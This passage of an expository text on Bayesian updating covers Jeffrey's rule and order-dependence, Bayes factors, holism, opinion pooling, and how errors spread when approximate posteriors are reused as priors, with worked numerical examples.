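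Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that the input should instead be a Bayes factor, β, that expresses how strongly the experience supports E. The reasoner multiplies her odds on E by β and then applies Jeffrey's rule to everything else. If she sees the right sock first, lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.3 takes a Bayes factor of 3/7, or about 0.43. If she has already seen the left sock, the right one starts at 0.68, and lowering it to 0.3 takes a Bayes factor of about 0.20, so she must have had a much better look at it. Similarly, the Bayes factor for the left sock is 4 if she sees it first and about 6.5 if she sees it second.

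If she enters Bayes factors of 4 for the left sock and 3/7 for the right one, the order no longer matters.

| What she enters | Left sock first | Right sock first |
|---|---|---|
| new probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 | left 0.63, right 0.30 | left 0.80, right 0.52 |
| Bayes factors of 4 and 3/7 | left 0.71, right 0.48 | left 0.71, right 0.48 |

As with certain evidence, each update only multiplies the probabilities of the four combinations by fixed numbers and rescales them. *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (Wagner, 2002) concludes that the order-dependence of Jeffrey's rule has caused "much unjustified concern". Wagner also proved a converse, that if all four combinations have positive probability, the two orders lead to the same beliefs only when the Bayes factor for each sock is the same in both orders.

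The effect of uncertain evidence has to be measured as a ratio of new odds to old odds. Jeffrey proposed using the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which is 1.6 when a glance raises the probability that the left sock is red from 0.5 to 0.8. But someone who started at 0.7 would then reach 1.12, which is not a probability. Wagner reports that Jeffrey later fixed this by rescaling. If we multiply the 0.7 for red by 1.6 and the 0.3 for green by 0.4, then rescale the results to sum to 1, the probability of red is about 0.90. Multiplying the odds of red by 4 gives the same result.

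Field had described β as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus, so the same stimulus should always have the same β. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that a person who kept glancing at the sock would then become almost certain of its colour, although she had learned hardly anything since the first glance. To avoid this, Wagner keeps Field's mathematics but drops the idea that the stimulus fixes β. A second glance in the same light can then have a Bayes factor close to 1, like the newspaper that reprints another's story.

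Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defends Jeffrey's rule without changing its inputs. Reversing the probabilities that a reasoner enters doesn't reverse the experiences that led to them, so the example doesn't show that the order of the experiences matters. Gyenis illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who both start with a probability of 2/3 for rain. Alice looks at the sky and lowers hers to 1/2. Bob first notices holes in the umbrella of RoboCop, who can get wet only if it rains. This makes Bob more confident that RoboCop will get wet, which raises his probability of rain to 3/4. He then looks at the sky and also lowers his probability to 1/2. Since Bob's probability fell further, he must have seen a clearer sky than Alice did.

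Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, argues that this defence answers one objection to the rule by conceding another. The rule is defective if the order of its inputs should make no difference, because it does. If only the order of the experiences should make no difference, then the rule takes the wrong kind of input, which is also a defect. The sock example supports Cassell's second point. Everyone who learns that the coin landed heads gets the same evidence, whatever they believed before. But a reasoner whose probability that the sock is red is now 0.8 could have received strong evidence, weak evidence or none, depending on their earlier probability.

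A Bayes factor is a better input in this respect, because it separates the new evidence for E from the earlier probability of E. The reasoner also needs to keep only her latest probabilities, as she does when evidence is certain. Since the update sets no probability to zero, she can undo a Bayes factor of 4 with one of 1/4. But the right Bayes factor for a glance may depend on her other beliefs.

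### Weisberg's dilemma

A sock that looks red is good evidence of a red sock in daylight, but not under a lamp that makes every sock look red. Holism is the view that what an experience supports depends in this way on background beliefs. Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that Jeffrey's rule can't satisfy both holism and order independence. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, lays out the difficulty as a set of requirements that seem plausible but contradict each other:

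- Before looking, the reasoner gives probability 0.1 to the sock being red.
- Before looking, she considers the sock's colour independent of whether there is a trick lamp.
- Looking raises the probability of red to 0.9, and she updates her other beliefs by Jeffrey's rule, with "red" and "not red" as the alternatives.
- If she then becomes certain that there is a trick lamp, the probability of red should fall back to 0.1.

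Since the lamp and the colour start out independent, the lamp is equally probable whether the sock is red or not. Rigidity keeps both conditional probabilities fixed when she looks, so the lamp and the colour remain independent. Learning about the lamp therefore leaves the probability of red at 0.9.

The order of events now matters. If she had known about the lamp before looking, then according to holism the sock's appearance should have had a Bayes factor of 1, leaving her credence at 0.1. If she looks first, the appearance gets a Bayes factor of 81, which raises her credence to 0.9, and learning about the lamp afterwards doesn't bring it back down. She could get the same result in both orders by using a Bayes factor of 81 even when she already knows about the lamp, but this ignores a background belief that clearly matters.

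### The wrong alternatives

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to alternatives for which rigidity fails, and Huber agrees. A red appearance is evidence about the lamp as well as the sock, so the alternatives should be the four combinations of colour and lighting.

To check this with numbers, suppose a red sock looks red in any light, and a sock of another colour looks red only under the trick lamp. Let the prior probability of the trick lamp be 1/81, independent of the sock's colour.

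| Combination | Before looking | After the sock looks red | After learning of the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, normal light | 0.099 | 0.889 | 0 |
| red, trick lamp | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| not red, normal light | 0.889 | 0 | 0 |
| not red, trick lamp | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.9 |
| **Total for red** | **0.1** | **0.9** | **0.1** |

The probability of red rises to 0.9 when she looks at the sock and falls back to 0.1 when she learns about the lamp, as holism requires. Looking at the sock also raises the probability of the lamp from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent. Rigidity fails for "red" and "not red" because the probability of the lamp, given that the sock is not red, rises from 1/81 to 1. She ends up with the same probabilities if she learns about the lamp first, because the sock is then certain to look red whatever its colour, so her probability of red stays at 0.1.

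Huber adds that Weisberg's requirements describe a strange state of mind. If looking affects only the reasoner's beliefs about the colour, and those beliefs have no bearing on the lamp, she has no idea whether her new confidence came from her eyes or from clairvoyance. She then has no reason to change her mind when she hears about the lighting.

This seems right as a defence of the formula, but the reasoner now has to find new probabilities for four combinations instead of two, and Jeffrey's rule doesn't provide a way to find them. The table's probabilities come from ordinary conditionalization on the sock's appearance, using a model of how socks look under each kind of light. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2013) takes a similar view of Weisberg's case. Jeffrey's rule can still be useful despite this example, but the problems of order and of where the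 inputs come from remain.

### Evidence that depends on a theory

Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, accepts Weisberg's criticism and proposes a different rule. Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. She thinks it equally likely to be red or green, and gives probability 0.9 to normal lighting and 0.1 to a trick light that can make the cube look either colour. On Gallow's account, her experience gives her the evidence "the cube is red" if the lighting is normal, and no evidence about the cube if it isn't. She should update separately within each theory and then take the average:

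P′(H) = Σ P(H | theory and the evidence it says she has) × P(theory)

Her new probability that the cube is red is 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. If she then learns that the lighting is a trick, her probability that the cube is red returns to 0.5. The probability of trick lighting stays at 0.1 when she sees the cube, which is correct here because the trick light was no more likely to make the cube look red than green.

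Conditionalizing instead on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red" would rule out only the combination of normal lighting and a green cube, so it would lower her probability of normal lighting from 9/10 to 9/11. If the cube had looked green, the corresponding statement would have lowered it by the same amount. A bookmaker who knows this can sell her a bet for $99 that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, then buy it back for $90 whatever colour the cube appears to be. Gallow argues that the new rule avoids this sure loss.

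Gallow concedes that conditionalizing on "the cube looks red" would give the same answers in this case, but thinks the same problem then arises for that proposition. Sabeen might later learn that someone had given her a drug that makes her a bad judge of how things look to her. If she had considered the drug irrelevant to how the cube looks, she would have no way to withdraw her belief that it looked red. A defender of the ordinary rules can again add the drug to the alternatives, but Gallow expects a further doubt to arise about whatever Sabeen then takes as her evidence. How serious this is depends on whether there are experiences a person can't be wrong about, which Gallow leaves open.

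If Sabeen applies Gallow's rule to her latest beliefs each time, the order of her experiences can matter, because different experiences may group the background theories in different ways. To avoid this, Gallow has her keep her initial probabilities and a list of all her theory-dependent evidence, and recalculate from the beginning whenever the list grows. Her latest beliefs alone are then not enough for the next update. A more general version of the rule also lets evidence that several theories agree on raise or lower the probabilities of those theories.

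Huber points out that both versions are special cases of Jeffrey's rule, applied to combinations of a theory and its evidence. They therefore don't show that Jeffrey's formula is wrong. Gallow adds a way to work out the inputs that the formula leaves open.

Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, gives up rigidity even for evidence that is certain. On this proposal, learning that a statement is true can also change the reasoner's view of what makes it true. For instance, the way she learns that at least one of two socks is red might make her think that the left one is red.

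### Combining opinions

Uncertain evidence also comes from other people. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider a reader who is 40 per cent confident that a candidate will win an election and then reads a columnist who is 80 per cent confident. She needs a new probability that the candidate will win, and she can then use Jeffrey's rule to adjust her beliefs about other races.

The obvious compromise is the average, 60 per cent. The alternative is multiplicative pooling. If her probability is p and the columnist's is q, the pooled probability is

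pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This multiplies her odds by the columnist's. Her odds are 2 to 3 and his are 4 to 1, so her new odds are 8 to 3, a probability of about 73 per cent. Mathematically, this is Field's rule with the columnist's odds as the Bayes factor, so the order in which she reads several columnists doesn't matter.

With averaging, the final probability can depend on the order in which the reader gets the evidence. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, the reader gives probability 0.3 to a win for both this candidate and a second one, 0.1 to the first alone, 0.2 to the second alone, and 0.4 to neither. Another columnist gives the second candidate 60 per cent. With averaging, her final probability for the first candidate is 0.603 if she reads about the first candidate first and 0.610 if she reads about the second one first. With multiplicative pooling, it is 22/29, or about 0.76,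 in either order.

The difference between those two averages is small, but Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplicative pooling is the only rule that meets four other conditions and makes the order irrelevant in every case. The result must rise with one person's probability when the other's is 1/2. It must be 1/2 when both probabilities are 1/2. It must not jump as one of the opinions changes. And it must not depend on who holds which opinion. This last condition is appropriate only when the two people are equally competent and well informed. Without such conditions, other rules would qualify, including one that gives the columnists' opinions no weight.

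The theorem also assumes that the reader's new probability depends only on her old one and the columnist's. Pettigrew and Weisberg acknowledge that her beliefs about his evidence could matter too, and they can make a large difference. Using his odds as a Bayes factor is correct if he started from even odds and his evidence is independent of hers given the election result. Suppose instead that both started from 10 per cent, because few such candidates win, and that independent evidence took her to 40 per cent and him to 80. His odds rose from 1:9 to 4:1, so his evidence has a Bayes factor of 36, and she should move to 96 per cent. But if his column only repeats a poll she has already taken into account, she should stay at 40.

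## When the posterior is only approximated

The proof that a posterior can replace past data assumes the posterior is exact. Outside the conjugate families, people can rarely write down the exact posterior, so they carry an approximation forward instead. An error that is negligible at first can grow with later updates until it determines the result.

### Dropping an unlikely hypothesis

A coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and a reasoner starts with even odds between the two. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.9 by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. To save effort, she drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below 1 per cent. She sees three heads and then four tails.

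| Flips so far | Exact probability of 0.1 | Her probability of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| two heads | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| three heads | 0.0014 | 0 |
| three heads, two tails | 0.1 | 0 |
| three heads, four tails | 0.9 | 0 |

After the third head, her beliefs differ from the exact posterior by 1/730. Four tails later, she is certain that the coin's probability of heads is 0.9, while the exact posterior gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that it is 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, so a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero.

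If she had applied the same rule to all seven flips at once, the odds would have been 9 to 1 in favour of 0.1 and she would have dropped nothing, so batch equivalence fails. Order independence also fails, because if the same flips alternate, starting with a tail, the probability of 0.1 moves between 0.9 and 0.5 and she ends with the right answer. Only prior sufficiency still holds, because her next belief depends on just her current belief and the new flip.

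She would have done much better to raise small probabilities to 1 per cent instead of dropping them. Raising 0.0014 to 0.01 is a larger change at the time than dropping it to 0, but after the four tails she would give 0.1 a probability of 0.985. That is too high, though it correctly favours 0.1.

Astronomers had a similar problem with BEHR, a program that compares a source's X-ray counts in two energy bands. According to *ab posteriori ad priori*, a 2007 post on an astrostatistics blog, Ian Evans noticed that the results of a sequential analysis seemed to depend on the order of the datasets. The program had been approximating each posterior before using it as the next prior, and its developers then corrected this.

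### Passing on a simpler distribution

Hooten, Johnson and Brost (2019) point out in *Making Recursive Bayesian Inference Accessible* that people often recommend using old posteriors as new priors, but researchers rarely do it. One obstacle is that the next analysis needs a formula for the old posterior, but the usual software produces samples. The standard advice is to fit a normal distribution to the samples, which Hooten and colleagues call "unsatisfying" because it links the two analyses only approximately.

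It is common all the same. Gelman (2025), in *Using Stan to do sequential Bayesian updating*, describes a problem that comes up in many applications: new data keep arriving, and refitting the model to everything each time is expensive. Gelman has sometimes passed on a normal distribution or a mixture of normals. At other times, he has passed on only the hyperparameters, which describe how the other parameters vary. (A bank with many branches could carry forward the average and spread of their default rates, and then estimate each branch's rate from new loans.)

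The post quotes Gaurav Sood's proposal to approximate the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariances as the samples. Sood warns that this may work badly when the posterior has several peaks, heavy tails or complicated dependence. Suppose the exact posterior for θ is an equal mixture of N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1). The matching normal distribution is N(0, 26). It puts about 30 per cent of the probability between −2 and 2, while the exact posterior puts about 0.1 per cent there. If the next measurement, with error variance 1, is 4, the exact posterior becomes almost exactly N(4.5, 0.5). Updating the fitted normal instead gives N(3.85, 0.96), with nearly twice the variance, because the fit lost the information that θ was close to either −5 or 5.

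Sood was responding to a method by Chenyang Zhong that puts a narrow normal distribution around each sample and averages the distributions. This keeps both peaks, but the user has to choose how narrow the distributions are, and evaluating the prior requires summing one term per sample.

A variational approximation is the member of a convenient family of distributions that is closest to the posterior, usually by a measure based on relative entropy. Many such families treat the unknowns as independent, which loses the same kind of information as in the two-bit example. The resulting approximations also tend to be overconfident. If two unknowns each have a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best approximation that treats them as independent gives each a variance of only 0.19.

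Suppose a measurement of the first unknown is 2, with error variance 1. Exact updating moves the first unknown's mean to 1 and the second's to 0.9. With the approximation, the first mean moves only to 0.32, because its prior variance is too small, and the second doesn't move at all.

### Passing on samples

A reasoner can also carry forward the samples. In a particle filter, each sample has a weight, and a new observation multiplies that weight by the probability of the observation under the sample's value of θ. The filter imposes no fixed shape on the posterior, so the samples can represent several peaks. But if θ does not change over time, updating never creates new values of it.

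Suppose she draws 1,000 values of θ from a uniform prior and then sees 900 heads in 1,000 flips. Only about 38 of her values lie within two posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean, and those 38 carry nearly all the weight. After 10,000 flips with the same proportion of heads, only about 12 values lie within that range. This concentration of weight on a few values is called sample degeneracy. Copying the values with large weights and discarding the others evens out the weights, but leaves her with many copies of the same few values.

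Hooten and colleagues propose a different way to reuse samples. The reasoner draws samples from the posterior for the first batch of data and stores them. For the second batch, she keeps a current value of θ and repeatedly picks a possible replacement at random from the stored samples. If the new data are more probable under the replacement, she accepts it. If the new data are a third as probable, she accepts it with probability 1/3. The values she visits form a sample from the posterior for both batches. When observations are independent given θ, she can do this without the old data or a formula for the old posterior, because the stored samples already reflect both.

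This would be exact with infinitely many stored samples. With finitely many, each stage can only keep or reject values from the previous stage, so the number of distinct values falls. *Making Recursive Bayesian Inference Robust* (Yoo, Barreto and Hooten, 2026) distinguishes this degeneracy from a second problem, where new data move the posterior to a region that had hardly any samples to begin with.

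For example, suppose the first batch gives the posterior N(0, 1) and the second batch is equivalent to a measurement of 8 with error variance 1. The exact posterior is then N(4, 1/2), which puts half its probability above 4. But we should expect fewer than one of 10,000 samples from N(0, 1) to exceed 4. The sampler will repeatedly draw the few largest values it has, and its output may not show that it lacks values where the exact posterior is concentrated.

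To address this, Yoo and colleagues run several chains in parallel. One uses the ordinary likelihood. The others, called hot chains, raise the likelihood to a power 1/τ, with τ greater than 1, which flattens it and spreads the samples out. If the original prior was nearly flat, τ = 4 turns an N(0, 1) posterior into N(0, 4), and about 230 of 10,000 samples then lie above 4. At regular intervals, the method proposes swapping current values between the ordinary chain and a hot one, and accepts or rejects the swap by a rule that keeps the ordinary chain targeting the correct posterior.

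One simulation used 1,000 observations from a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution, with the first batch deliberately given too few extreme values. The original method ended with the wrong mixture proportion, while the new one, with four hot chains, closely matched an analysis of all the data. Another simulation fitted a straight line to 100 points with outliers in the second batch. The new method again matched the full analysis and the old one did not. The fitted model made no allowance for outliers, however, so the posterior that the new method recovered was correct only for a misspecified model.

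The method can still fail if even the hottest chain misses the region where the final posterior lies. Yoo and colleagues suggest making that chain nearly as spread out as the prior. A more important drawback here is that the rule for swaps compares how well two values of θ fit all the data so far, including earlier batches. The reasoner therefore has to keep the old data, which the posterior was supposed to replace, or at least their likelihood at every value of θ that she might swap.

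### A neural network that forgot

A neural network that learns one task and then trains on another often loses its ability to do the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have tried to prevent this with sequential updating, treating the network's weights as θ and using the posterior after the first task as the prior for the second. With variational approximations to the posterior, this worked barely better than ordinary training.

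Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, tested whether the variational approximation was to blame by replacing it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that draws from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. They used a small network with ten hidden units on five tasks, each of which involved sorting points in a plane into two classes. After each task, they fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the posterior samples and used it as the prior for the next task.

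The network still forgot the earlier tasks. It did no better than it did with a much cruder variational approximation, and worse than a variational method that gave each task its own output layer. But when Kessler and colleagues trained the same network on all five tasks together, it classified every test point correctly. So the model could represent a solution to all the tasks, but sequential updating failed to find it.

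They checked that the sampler had converged and that the fitted mixture predicted the current task as well as the original samples did. They concluded that the mixture had removed probability from regions of weight space that mattered for the next task. This is the same failure as discarding a hypothesis because its probability is below 1 per cent. The discarded regions barely affected predictions for the data so far, so testing the approximation on the current task couldn't reveal the loss.

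In the second example, the updates are exact because the model assumes a single fixed mean with a normal prior. The observations come from two tasks of 110 steps each, normally distributed with mean −1 in the first and mean 1 in the second. The estimate settles near −1, then climbs during the second task and ends near 0, the average over both. If the first task has 20 observations and the second has 200, it ends near 0.82. With an error variance of 1, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.07 in both cases, so the posterior is concentrated around a value that was not the true mean in either task.

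Analysing all 220 observations together would give the same answer, so the problem is the model. A model that allowed for two means could have estimated both. Training the neural network on all the data at once succeeded but updating it sequentially did not, so the problem there was the approximation.

Kessler and colleagues concluded that updating beliefs about all of a network's weights was the wrong approach. They instead described each class by a typical point, updated a simple conjugate model of those points, and stored 200 examples from each task to keep training the rest of the network. This method reached 94 per cent accuracy on a standard test with handwritten digits, introduced two at a time. A variational method reached 33 per cent without stored examples and 53 per cent with them, so the new method's advantage came partly from its model and partly from keeping some old data.

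### How far one error can spread

Wang and Gorodetsky (2025), in *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches*, prove a limit on how much an update can magnify an earlier error, whatever the method of approximation. One of their measures of error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They assume only that the likelihood has an upper limit. An update then multiplies the total variation by at most

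highest likelihood of the observation under any θ ÷ probability the exact reasoner gave to it

A surprising observation can therefore magnify an old error a great deal, while an expected one can't.

The error of the reasoner who dropped a hypothesis equals this limit. The highest likelihood of four tails under any hypothesis is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. After three heads, an exact reasoner gives four tails a probability of just under 0.001. The ratio of these two numbers is 657, and multiplying it by the original error of 1/730 gives a limit of 0.9.

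When each update is approximated, the upper bound on the total error is the sum of the individual errors, each multiplied by the factors for all later updates. Wang and Gorodetsky describe the total error as stable because it stays finite whenever the individual errors do. This is a weak guarantee for total variation distance, which can never exceed 1. Each factor is at least 1 because an average likelihood can't exceed the highest one, so the bound tends to grow with the number of updates. Wang and Gorodetsky acknowledge that it can't explain why errors often shrink in practice.

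They also give a version that the reasoner can calculate without knowing the exact posterior, using the probabilities she gave to the observations. The reasoner who dropped a hypothesis gave each tail a probability of 0.1, so her factor is 9⁴, or 6,561, and her calculated limit on the error is about 9. A limit above 1 guarantees nothing, but it is a sign that the data have been very surprising and that her approximation may no longer be safe.

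Wang and Gorodetsky also find conditions under which an update reduces the error. Roughly, the exact and approximate distributions should agree where the likelihood is high and differ mainly where it is low. If the first three heads had been followed by three more, the dropped hypothesis would have had an exact probability of about 1 in 531,000, and the error would have almost vanished, but dropping a hypothesis that is true causes serious error.

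A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate result. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a sampler that repeatedly updates blocks of parameters, using a neural network for some of them. The paper constructs cases where the network's error, averaged over the true posterior, is arbitrarily small, but the sampler ends up almost entirely wrong. This happens because the network is inaccurate at values that are rare under the true posterior, and once the sampler reaches those values, it tends to stay there. The problem was less serious in the paper's applications to real data.

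### When approximate predictions stay good

An approximate posterior can also be judged by how much worse it makes forecasts. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, measures the loss of each forecast as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In ordinary models with a fixed number of parameters, an exact Bayesian's total loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew θ from the start by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of observations.

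Ohn proves that, up to a constant factor, using an approximate posterior adds at most the sum over all steps of

εα + α²

Here ε is the typical distance between the exact posterior and the true θ, and α is the typical distance between the approximate and exact posteriors. In ordinary models, ε shrinks like 1/√t after t observations. If α shrinks at the same rate, each step adds about 2/t to the total, which reaches about 15 after 1,000 observations and 29 after a million, so the approximate forecasts remain nearly as good as the exact ones. If α instead stays at 0.1, the total is about 16 after 1,000 observations but more than 10,000 after a million.

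An approximation can therefore be imperfect, but with more data its error must shrink roughly as fast as the exact posterior concentrates around the true value of θ. The theorem assumes that this value stays fixed and that small changes in beliefs cause suitably small changes in predictions.

Meeting this standard may require the old data. In Ohn's first example, the reasoner draws new samples after every observation, and the calculation uses all the past observations. The example shows that approximate forecasts can be good, but not that she can discard the old data.

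Another of the examples does save memory. Suppose there are infinitely many coins, each with its own bias. At each step, the reasoner learns which coin is next and then sees it flipped. Some coins come up much more often than others, and the rare ones are generally closer to fair. She keeps counts only for the most common coins and leaves her beliefs about the rest at the prior. If the jth coin comes up with probability proportional to 1/j², and the biases shrink at a suitable rate, the number of coins she needs to count grows like the fifth root of the number of flips, while the number of different coins she has seen grows like the square root. After 100,000 flips, these are 10 and about 316, up to constant factors. She discards most of the detail in the exact posterior, but her forecasts are about as good, because the coins she doesn't count seldom appear and she already knows roughly how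 they behave.

Ohn also reports recent results by Lee and colleagues showing that, under suitable conditions, the errors from repeated variational updates can become negligible, so the final posterior is as good as one computed from all the data together. Their first result uses batches of data, and a second achieves this in a single pass without needing ever larger batches. Both results apply to posteriors that approach a normal distribution as data accumulate. The posterior over a neural network's weights can have many separate peaks, so these results don't contradict what Kessler and colleagues found.

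### Errors that a moving quantity forgets

When the unknown quantity changes over time, old errors can fade. Suppose someone secretly swaps the 0.9 coin for the 0.1 coin, or the reverse, with probability 0.05 before each flip after the first. A reasoner who allows for this, but still drops hypotheses below 1 per cent, again drops 0.1 after three heads, but the possibility of a swap brings it back to 5 per cent before the next flip. If three tails follow, the error in her probability for 0.1 rises from 0.008 when she drops it to 0.03 after the first tail, then falls below 0.003 after the third. By then, she and an exact reasoner both give 0.1 a probability of about 0.97.

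González, Akyıldız and colleagues (2026), in *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering Under Model Misspecification*, study a harder case, in which the reasoner has the wrong model of how the quantity moves and so makes a new error at every step. They assume that she has the right model of the measurements, as might happen when engineers can calibrate a sensor better than they can describe the system it observes. Let ε now be the largest error that one step of the wrong dynamics can introduce. Suppose also that, on average, updates never widen the gap between her beliefs and the correct ones, and that a full cycle of prediction and update multiplies the gap by at most C, where C is less than 1. In the long run, the average error is then at most

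ε/(1 − C)

With ε = 0.02 and C = 0.8, the limit is 0.1 in total variation. With the same ε and C = 0.99, it is 2, which is too large to be informative. Small errors in the dynamics are therefore tolerable only if the system and the measurements together make their effects on the reasoner's posterior fade quickly enough.

The assumption about updates does not always hold. González and colleagues show that updating on the same measurement can move two sets of beliefs further apart, even on average and even when every distribution is normal. For a single quantity with normal beliefs, they prove that this can't happen on average if the mistaken reasoner's predictive variance is at least as large as the correct one. In that setting, overestimating uncertainty is safer than underestimating it, but variational approximations tend to underestimate it.

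### Language models as sequential predictors

We can compare a language model's prediction of the next coin flip in a series with a posterior predictive. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that models often started with a biased prior but then updated in a broadly Bayesian way as they saw more flips. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a stricter test, which requires a forecast to equal the weighted average of the forecasts that could follow it. This condition also appears in Cripps's work on updating rules. The models they tested violated it, and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. The two results are compatible, since forecasts can move in roughly the right way and still fail an exact condition. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical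 Understanding of Transformer Attention*, identifies assumptions under which attention, the operation that lets a model combine information from earlier text, computes the mean of a posterior. Chedid stresses that this doesn't guarantee good predictions, because a mean can leave out information needed for the next prediction. A model that can attend to every earlier flip can still use all the data, so even perfect forecasts wouldn't show that it carries a posterior forward in place of the data.

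## What is lost when the data are thrown away

An exact posterior keeps all the information in the data about θ if the model is right. But people often come to doubt a model after using it, or think of a hypothesis it left out. They may then need details of the data that they no longer have.

### Two records with the same count

Suppose ten flips of a coin give HHHHHTTTTT and another ten give HHTHTTHTTH. Both records contain five heads. If the flips are independent given θ and the prior is uniform, each record has probability 1/2772 and leads to a Beta(6, 6) posterior. Someone who is sure of this model can keep the counts and discard the order.

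The first record might make her less sure, because the coin changed sides only once. Perhaps each flip depends on the one before. A simple model of this has two parameters, the probability of heads after a head and the probability of heads after a tail. Suppose she gives each a uniform prior and thinks the first flip is equally likely to land either way. In the first record, heads is followed by heads four times and by tails once, which contributes a factor of 1/30. Tails is followed by tails four times, which contributes 1/5. With 1/2 for the first flip, the record has probability 1/300. For the second record, the factors are 1/20, 1/60 and 1/2, so its probability is 1/2400.

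| What she kept | Probability if flips are independent | Probability if each depends on the last | Bayes factor for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHHHHTTTTT | 1/2772 | 1/300 | 9.2 |
| HHTHTTHTTH | 1/2772 | 1/2400 | 1.2 |
| only "five heads in ten flips" | 1/11 | 1/6 | 1.8 |

If she kept only the count, she can still compare the models by adding up the probabilities of all 252 orders with five heads. But this gives a Bayes factor of 1.8 whichever record she saw, which is much too low for the first and too high for the second. Her predictions should also depend on the record. If she started with even odds between the models, her probability of heads on the next flip should be about 0.20 after the first record and 0.41 after the second.

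The count is sufficient if the flips are independent, but not if each flip depends on the previous one. De Heide's theorem that a sufficient statistic is good enough for every later decision therefore covers only decisions within the model. To allow for both models, an analyst could store the first flip and the count of each of the four possible pairs of successive flips. If she later suspected that each flip depends on the previous two, that would not be enough.

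### Checking whether the model fits

She can also test the assumption of independent flips without specifying an alternative model. If the flips are independent, all 252 orders with five heads are equally probable, whatever θ is. Only two of them, HHHHHTTTTT and TTTTTHHHHH, switch between heads and tails just once, so the probability of only one switch is 2/252, or 0.8 per cent. The second record has six switches, close to the average of five.

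This test uses the information that the sufficient statistic leaves out. Once she knows the count, the order does not help her estimate θ. But the model still makes a definite prediction about the order, and she can check that prediction only if she kept the original data.

The same is true of measurements. With an N(0, 1) prior and an error variance of 1, readings of 100 and −94 lead to the same posterior as readings of 2 and 4. But two readings of the same quantity should differ by only about 1.4, so the 100 and −94 would reveal a problem with the instrument that we couldn't detect from the posterior alone.

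A Bayesian might object that every order of the flips is equally improbable, so an improbable result can't count against the model by itself. There has to be a reason to look at the number of changes rather than another feature, usually a vague idea of an alternative, such as dependence between flips. This is a fair objection to rejecting the model on the 0.8 per cent alone. But that figure is still a good reason to look for another model, and she would need the record to evaluate that model.

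She could run some checks as the data arrive, such as counting the changes, but she would have to choose the checks before discarding the data. A running product of her predictions is useful for comparing models she has used from the start, but it would not have helped here because it is 1/2772 for both records.

### What she can get back from the posterior

The prior can still be changed after the data are thrown away. Suppose an auditor thinks the bank's Beta(2, 5) prior is too pessimistic and prefers Beta(2, 20). The auditor can divide the old prior out of the Beta(28, 179) posterior and multiply by the new one, which gives Beta(28, 194) and lowers the mean from 13.5 to 12.6 per cent. This works only if the bank recorded its old prior and that prior is positive wherever the auditor's is.

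The bank can also remove an observation by dividing by its likelihood. If one of the 26 defaults turns out to be a clerical error and the borrower repaid, the posterior becomes Beta(27, 180). The bank doesn't need to know which loan it was, only that the wrong entry was a default. With measurements, the reasoner has to remember the value of the mistaken reading. If one of the readings of 2 and 4 was a mistake, her posterior should be N(1, 1/2) if it was the 4 and N(2, 1/2) if it was the 2.

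Correcting a mistaken observation also requires correcting the likelihoods of any later observations that depended on it. In the model where each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability θ, a wrong entry for one day affects the comparisons with both the day before and the day after.

Dividing a posterior by the likelihood of a mistaken observation can't undo the update if that likelihood was zero for some values of θ. For example, an analyst observes 3, 7 and 5 from a uniform distribution between 0 and θ, and keeps only the maximum and the count. If the 7 was a misprint, the other two observations rule out only values of θ below 5. But her posterior is zero everywhere below 7 and her summary doesn't include the 5, so she can't recover the correct posterior.

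### Three ways to keep a memory

Conditionalizing on evidence treated as certain always assigns zero probability to whatever the evidence rules out. Skyrms considers three remedies, which differ in what they can restore. Suppose a detective has four suspects, with probabilities of 0.4 for Ann, 0.3 for Ben, 0.24 for Carl and 0.06 for Dora. A witness says that the thief was tall, which rules out Carl and Dora, but later admits to making this up.

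If the detective uses Bill Tait's method of storing old probabilities alongside new ones, the entry for Carl is (0.24, 0) after the witness speaks, and ((0.24, 0), 0) after one more update. If she later learns something she had ruled out, she can update from the most recent state in which it had a positive probability. But after 100 updates, she has to store 101 numbers for every proposition.

She could instead leave Carl and Dora a combined probability of 0.001, split in the old proportions, with 0.0008 for Carl and 0.0002 for Dora. This takes no extra storage, but such probabilities shrink quickly. If ten independent pieces of evidence each leave a probability of 0.001 for what they exclude, a possibility that all ten exclude has a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

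Infinitesimal traces are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They come in ever smaller orders, so each update can move old memories down one order without erasing them. They preserve slightly less than Tait's method does. If the detective learns that the thief was tall and then that the thief was short, Tait's pairs still show her mistake, but the infinitesimals no longer do.

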